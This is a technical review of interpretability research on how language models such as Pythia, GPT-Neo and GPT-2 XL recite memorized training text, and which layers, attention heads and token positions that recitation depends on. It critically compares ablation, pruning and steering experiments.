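Lasy and colleagues found it easier to remove recitation than to induce it. They say this contradicts the finding by Stoehr and colleagues that memorized paragraphs are harder to disturb than others. To reconcile the two findings, they propose that a small trigger circuit determines when the model uses memorized text, while the text is stored throughout the network. The trigger would then be easy to disrupt even though the stored text is hard to change. They add that safeguards against recitation might therefore work better if they target the trigger.

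The two findings are compatible because they make different comparisons. Stoehr and colleagues compared memorized text with non-memorized text, while Lasy and colleagues compared blocking a recitation with inducing one. A recitation can be harder to disturb than an ordinary continuation and still be easier to stop than to start. Lasy and colleagues also describe memorized passages as resistant to changes in the weights with the largest gradients, although those changes did reduce recitation in the unlearning experiment.

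The choice of prompts would also make the trigger look fragile even if it were robust in normal use. Lasy and colleagues selected prompts at divergence points because a single token there decides what follows, and these prompts are shorter than the full prefixes that Stoehr and colleagues altered.

Other work still gives the proposal some support. Altered prompts often brought back passages that Huang and colleagues had tried to make models unlearn, as we would expect if unlearning had mainly damaged access to the text. The distributed triggers they found are also compatible with a small circuit, which could respond to many different patterns.

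The evidence for a diffuse store is weaker. Lasy and colleagues inferred it from how hard memorized text is to change, and didn't look for the store itself. In Eichin and colleagues' Pythia experiments, removing a few weights, mostly in the lower attention and MLP layers, ended recitation. If those weights hold much of the text, rather than serving as a shared trigger, the store isn't very diffuse.

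The proposal also doesn't quite fit the transfer results. If the trigger only starts a recitation, disrupting it should have little effect once the model is reciting, but patching the 141 edges also stopped recitations that were already under way. The circuit would have to act again at every token, which makes it harder to distinguish from the mechanism the model uses to predict any next word. To tell them apart, a researcher could patch the 141 edges while the model recites from full 50-token prefixes, and also while it continues unseen biographies with equal confidence. If the circuit is a trigger for memorized text, patching it should disrupt the recitations far more than the unseen biographies.

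## Switching off attention heads and blocks to see what recitation needs

Lasy and colleagues stopped recitations by patching a small circuit, but they didn't test whether the patch also disrupts text the model hasn't memorized. Other researchers have switched off larger parts of a model, from single attention layers to more than half of its heads, and also measured ordinary performance. In their experiments, recitation needed attention in every part of the network, while standard benchmarks depended much less on attention in the last quarter of the layers. Only weak evidence supports some researchers' conclusion that memorization takes place mainly in those late layers, partly because very slight damage is enough to end an exact recitation.

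### How slight damage ends a recitation

A model passes the fifty-token test only if all 50 tokens are correct, so even a small error rate per token can cause many failures. If each token has a 99% chance of staying correct after some intervention, given that the earlier ones did, the model recites the whole continuation with a probability of 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60%.

| Chance that each token stays correct | 16 tokens | 32 tokens | 50 tokens |
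|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 85.1% | 72.5% | 60.5% |
| 97% | 61.4% | 37.7% | 21.8% |
| 95% | 44.0% | 19.4% | 7.7% |

Most measures of ordinary performance are far less sensitive than recitation to small error rates. In the LAMBADA benchmark, for example, a model reads a passage and predicts its last word, and GPT-2 XL gets about 61.3% of these words right. If an intervention made 3% of the correct answers wrong, the score would drop to 59.5%, which looks negligible. The same error rate per token would cause an error in 78% of 50-token recitations. Someone comparing the two figures might conclude that the intervention specifically affected memorized text, although the error rate per prediction was the same in both tasks.

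The table is only a rough guide, because errors tend to cluster in the same passages and the model usually scores recited tokens far above the alternatives. Both effects make a recitation more likely to stay intact. A good control would count errors token by token under teacher forcing, which gives the model the true preceding text at every position so that one mistake doesn't cause the next. It would also do this for unmemorized text that the model predicts with equal confidence.

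### Bypassing attention one layer at a time

*Analyzing Memorization in Large Language Models through the Lens of Model Attribution* (Menta, Agrawal and Agarwal, 2025) studied GPT-Neo models with 1.3 and 2.7 billion weights and Pythia models with 1.4, 2.8, 6.9 and 12 billion. For each family it used 15,000 training passages, more than 90% of which the models could recite at every size. GPT-Neo had to produce 50 tokens from a 150-token prefix, and Pythia 32 tokens from a 32-token prefix.

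To bypass an attention layer, the researchers forced every head in it to attend only to the current position. They didn't replace the layer's output with zeros because this can make a model generate gibberish. With the layer bypassed, a head's output at position t is W_O × vₜ, the position's value vector multiplied by the head's output matrix. The layer still adds to the residual stream but brings in nothing from earlier words. In the newsletter example, the vector at "from" would keep whatever earlier layers had gathered from "The D.C. Brief" but gather nothing more from it at the bypassed layer. The MLP blocks work as before.

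GPT-Neo 1.3B has 24 layers. Bypassing attention in a single layer from the last quarter (18–24) greatly reduced exact recitation, while benchmark scores barely changed and perplexity on Wikipedia text rose little. Bypassing attention in an early layer also ended nearly all recitation, but benchmark scores dropped to chance level and the model no longer wrote coherent sentences. The other models showed the same pattern, although a single bypass reduced recitation less in the larger Pythia models. The paper plots these results without listing the values.

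When Menta and colleagues bypassed a quarter of the layers at once, exact recitation fell to nearly zero in all six models, whichever quarter they chose. The last quarter stood out only because bypassing it did the least harm to other tasks. Their conclusion that attention in the deeper layers is primarily responsible for memorization is too strong, because the experiment shows that recitation needs attention at every depth.

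The benchmarks are also a weak check for damage. Several are multiple choice, and a model may still do well on those after losing some accuracy on individual words. With the first layer bypassed, a model sometimes scored high even though it couldn't write a coherent sentence. The researchers also scored recitation by the share of positions at which the output matched the training text, but this measure has a similar weakness to exact match. If the model inserts one extra word, every later token is out of place and may count as wrong.

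Menta and colleagues support their results with a mathematical bound on how far a bypass can move the vector at the last position. For a simplified network with one layer, it is

size of the change ≤ (1 + ‖W‖) × M × (1 − α) + approximation error.

Here α is the attention the position already gives itself, M is the largest distance between its vector and any other position's, and ‖W‖ is the largest factor by which the MLP block can stretch a vector. If ‖W‖ is 1, M is 10 and α is 0.9, the change is at most 2, ignoring the error term. The next layer can multiply this change by up to (1 + ‖W‖)(1 + α), which is 3 if ‖W‖ is 1 and α is 0.5, so the limit rises to 6.

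The bound explains why an early bypass can do more harm than a late one, since more layers can amplify the change. But it applies to any text, memorized or not, so it gives no reason to expect late attention to matter especially for recall. It is also consistent with the simpler explanation that a late bypass slightly damages predictions on all text, but only exact recitation is sensitive enough to show it. The size of the damage also depends on what the heads normally do. Lv and colleagues found that most heads in the final layer of several models attend to the first position of the text. In such a head α is close to zero, so a bypass replaces nearly all of its usual output.

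### Early layers or late ones

These results seem to conflict with evidence that the early layers matter for recitation. In GPT-Neo 125M, the gradients for memorized paragraphs were concentrated in the lower layers, where the rare-token head (head 2 in layer 1) also stood out. In Pythia 1B, zeroing a single head in the first layer ended most recitations. Eichin and colleagues also ended recitation by removing small sets of weights, both in Pythia 1B and in models with up to 2.8 billion weights. They could choose those weights using information from as early as step 2,000 of 143,000 in training.

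The results conflict partly because the interventions differ in size. Removing one head or a few weights from an early layer can show whether they matter especially for recitation, but bypassing all the layer's attention can't, because it ruins the model. The studies also used different models. The smallest one that Menta and colleagues tested has about ten times as many weights as GPT-Neo 125M, and Eichin and colleagues found no single critical head in Pythia models of 1.4 billion weights or more.

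Early and late layers may also both be necessary, for different reasons. The early layers might identify the passage on their own, while the late layers mainly raise the probability of a word that already ranks first (confidence boosting). Bypassing one late layer would then leave most words unchanged, but another word could rank first wherever the top two probabilities are close. One changed word in 50 is enough to prevent an exact match.

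### Passages the model guesses and passages it recalls

Another way to reconcile the findings, proposed in *Guess or Recall?*, is that early and late layers matter for different kinds of memorized text. The paper uses 64-token passages from the Pile and counts a passage as memorized if a Pythia model exactly reproduces the last 32 tokens when given the first 32. It sorts passages into three kinds.

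| Kind | Definition | Most informative layers in Pythia 12B |
|---|---|---|
| Guess | The model recites the passage, and the prefix largely determines the continuation, for example through repetition | Lower layers, with a peak at layer 6 |
| Recall | The model recites the passage, and it doesn't qualify as Guess | Layers 31–36, with a peak at the last layer |
| Non-memorized | The model doesn't recite the passage | Middle layers |

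The researchers separated Guess from Recall using rules for repeating patterns and overlapping words. With their settings, a passage counts as Guess if the prefix constrains roughly half of the continuation.

The researchers found the informative layers by training small image-recognition networks on attention patterns. For each layer, the attention from every token to every earlier one forms a 64 × 64 grid, which the networks can treat as an image. The researchers then traced which parts of these images supported the correct kind and not the others. For Guess, they found diagonal lines, which appear when each token of the continuation attends to the matching place in an earlier copy. For Recall, the informative connections ran from each token to the few just before it.

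The classifiers identified all three kinds well, with an F1 of at least 89.0% for each. F1 combines how many passages of a kind a classifier finds with how often it is right. An earlier scheme with four kinds, which separated often-duplicated passages from rare ones, scored as low as 64.7%. Three kinds are easier to tell apart than four, but after rescaling so that random guessing gets 0, the lowest scores are still 84% for three kinds and 53% for four. The researchers conclude that frequent duplication makes memorization more likely but doesn't lead to a different attention mechanism.

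They classified 54% of the passages in Stoehr and colleagues' dataset as code, which is easier to guess because of its strict syntax. They therefore propose that the early-layer findings in GPT-Neo mostly describe guessing, while Menta and colleagues disrupted the late connections used for recall. But Eichin and colleagues excluded code from their Pythia experiments and still found that recitation was most sensitive to the lower layers. This doesn't refute the proposal, because some of their passages could be repetitive prose that would count as Guess, but it does mean that code alone can't explain the early-layer evidence.

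The Recall group is also broader than its name suggests, because it includes every recited passage that fails the test for Guess, even if the model could predict much of it from a general knowledge of English. The researchers themselves suggest that the late connections use language modeling to fill in words between memorized ones, but it isn't clear why ordinary text would then need these connections less.

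The researchers also didn't switch off any part of the language model, so their evidence is indirect. They suggest repeating Menta and colleagues' ablations separately for each kind of passage. If the researchers' account is right, bypassing late attention should disrupt Recall much more than Guess.

### Removing heads that a benchmark doesn't need

Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro chose attention heads to remove without using any memorized text. They looked for heads that GPT-2 XL, Pythia 2.8B and Pythia 6.9B could do without on a benchmark, then measured how much recitation survived. They gave each head a gate with a value between 0 and 1, kept the model's own weights fixed, and trained the gates to lower

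max(0, loss with gates − original loss) + 0.0001 × (sum of the gate values).

A head stays on if its gate is above 0.5. Closing 400 fully open gates lowers the second term by 0.04, so it is worthwhile if the benchmark loss rises by less than that. After 1,000 training steps, the researchers kept the set of heads that had given the lowest loss relative to the original model. They ran the procedure once with WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and once with LAMBADA. In each case, they trained the gates on one part of the benchmark and ran the final test on another.

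The tests used prefixes of 16, 32 and 50 tokens, and each required a continuation of the same length. The sample was 20,000 memorized sequences for each Pythia model and 4,800–5,590 for GPT-2 XL. The table shows the percentage of sequences that each model still recited with the heads not needed for WikiText-103 switched off, and with the same number of randomly chosen heads switched off.

| | GPT-2 XL | Pythia 2.8B | Pythia 6.9B |
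|---|---|---|---|
| Heads removed | 729 of 1,200 | 396 of 1,024 | 374 of 1,024 |
| 16 tokens: selected / random | 5.6 / 2.5 | 23.6 / 26.8 | 21.1 / 24.5 |
| 32 tokens: selected / random | 8.5 / 6.0 | 14.4 / 21.6 | 17.5 / 23.8 |
| 50 tokens: selected / random | 23.0 / 19.0 | 23.9 / 23.3 | 21.0 / 21.6 |
| WikiText perplexity before | 10.08 | 7.56 | 6.90 |
| Perplexity after: selected / random | 9.16 / 146.82 | 7.32 / 18.30 | 6.73 / 17.20 |

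Selecting heads with LAMBADA removed fewer of them (244–558), and 20–56% of the recitations survived. Accuracy on LAMBADA changed by about half a percentage point at most, whereas random removal cut it to 20–41%. (For GPT-2 XL, the paper lists the same recitation counts for random removal in both experiments, although the numbers of heads differ, so one set of counts is probably wrong.) The paper doesn't say which layers the removed heads came from, so its results don't show whether recitation depends more on early or late layers.

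In the Pythia models, switching off random heads reduced recitation about as much as switching off the selected ones, but the effects on the benchmark were very different. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro point out that a badly damaged model will trivially fail to recite, and they argue that their method avoids this problem because performance stays intact. But they measured performance only on the benchmark they had used to choose the heads. The gates may have found a subset of heads that suits Wikipedia prose, which would explain why perplexity improved. The Pythia sequences come from the Pile, which also contains code, emails and web pages, and the pruned models may have become as poor at those kinds of text as the randomly damaged ones.

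In one comparison on the models' own training data, the top-ranked token in Pythia 2.8B led the second by an average of 8.79 logits in recited text and 2.01 in unmemorized text. Pruning with WikiText reduced these leads to 3.60 and 1.86. A lead of 8.79 makes the top token about 6,600 times as probable as the next one, and a lead of 3.60 about 37 times. Pruning therefore reduced the model's confidence much more in recited text, but a lead of 2.01 also has less room to fall. This measure also doesn't show whether the top-ranked token is correct. The researchers leave a comparison with unmemorized text of equal predictability to future work.

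Before pruning, attention was also more concentrated during recitation. In Pythia 2.8B, heads put more than 95% of their attention on a single token 1.4 times as often in memorized text as in unmemorized text. In GPT-2 XL, they did so 1.8 times as often. Pruning narrowed the difference in both models. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro suggest that many heads jointly support the memorized continuation, but they describe this evidence as correlational.

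In GPT-2 XL, 50-token recitations survived pruning about four times as often as 16-token ones, even though a constant error rate per token would make long recitations fail more often. This implies an average stability per token of 97.1% for the long recitations and 83.5% for the short ones. Longer prefixes probably provide more cues, and passages that a model can recite for 50 tokens may be more firmly memorized.

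### Token positions that carry the recitation

Zhang, Shang and Li (2026), in *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens*, looked for the positions in a sequence where memory makes the most difference. They compared the model with a reference model that had seen the sequence less often, and scored each token by

ω = log(probability in the model) − log(probability in the reference).

Suppose the text gives someone's phone number. If the model gives the word "is" a probability of 95% and the reference gives it 93%, ω is 0.02. If they give the next digit 90% and 10%, ω is 2.2. A high score can also reflect ordinary learning, especially if the reference is an early checkpoint that is worse at English. Across 12 combinations of models and datasets, the top 10% of positions accounted for 30–89% of the total positive score. Having seen a text therefore helps much more on some tokens than on others,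 although about half or more of them usually benefit a little.

To test which positions recitation depends on, the researchers intervened in Pythia 2.8B at layer 22, about two-thirds of the way through the network. They read the residual stream along one direction and, whenever the value exceeded a threshold, subtracted a correction along another. When they allowed the correction at any position, the model still reproduced 8.5% of 505 sequences exactly. Exempting numbers, names, function words or punctuation, one class at a time, raised this only to 8.9–9.3%, so no single class of words seems essential for stopping a recitation. Restricting the correction to positions where the model was reciting gave 9.7%, so correcting other positions added little.

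Individual tokens also rarely seem decisive. In a separate analysis of 111 recited sequences, Zhang and colleagues classed 76% of single-token test outcomes as redundant and 4% as critical to the exact wording. This agrees with Huang and colleagues' finding that many recited tokens don't depend on any one location in the prefix. The experiment provides weaker evidence about layers, because a correction can interrupt information passing through layer 22 even if that layer doesn't contribute to recall.

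The study's results also help show how much of the lost recitation could come from general damage to the model. Before the correction, the model reproduced the first 20 tokens exactly for 66.5% of 480 memorized sequences. Afterward it did so for 14.2%, so about 21% of these recitations survived. In a teacher-forced test on 1,174 random passages from the Pile that the model didn't recite, the correction turned 5.8% of all predictions from right to wrong. If recited tokens went wrong at the same rate, 0.942²⁰, or 30%, of the recitations would survive. This estimate is too high, because the 5.8% is a share of all predictions, including those that were already wrong.

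General damage could therefore account for most or all of the drop if it affected recited and ordinary text equally. The correction probably affects recited tokens more, because they usually have a larger lead, but these figures alone aren't enough to confirm it. The researchers also compared two versions of the correction that each changed about 3.3% of ordinary predictions from right to wrong. One acted only after two positions in a row exceeded the threshold, and reduced recitation by 49.0 percentage points. The other could act at a single position but had a higher threshold, and reduced recitation by 45.4 points. With equal damage to ordinary text, the choice of positions therefore made a difference of only 3.6 points.
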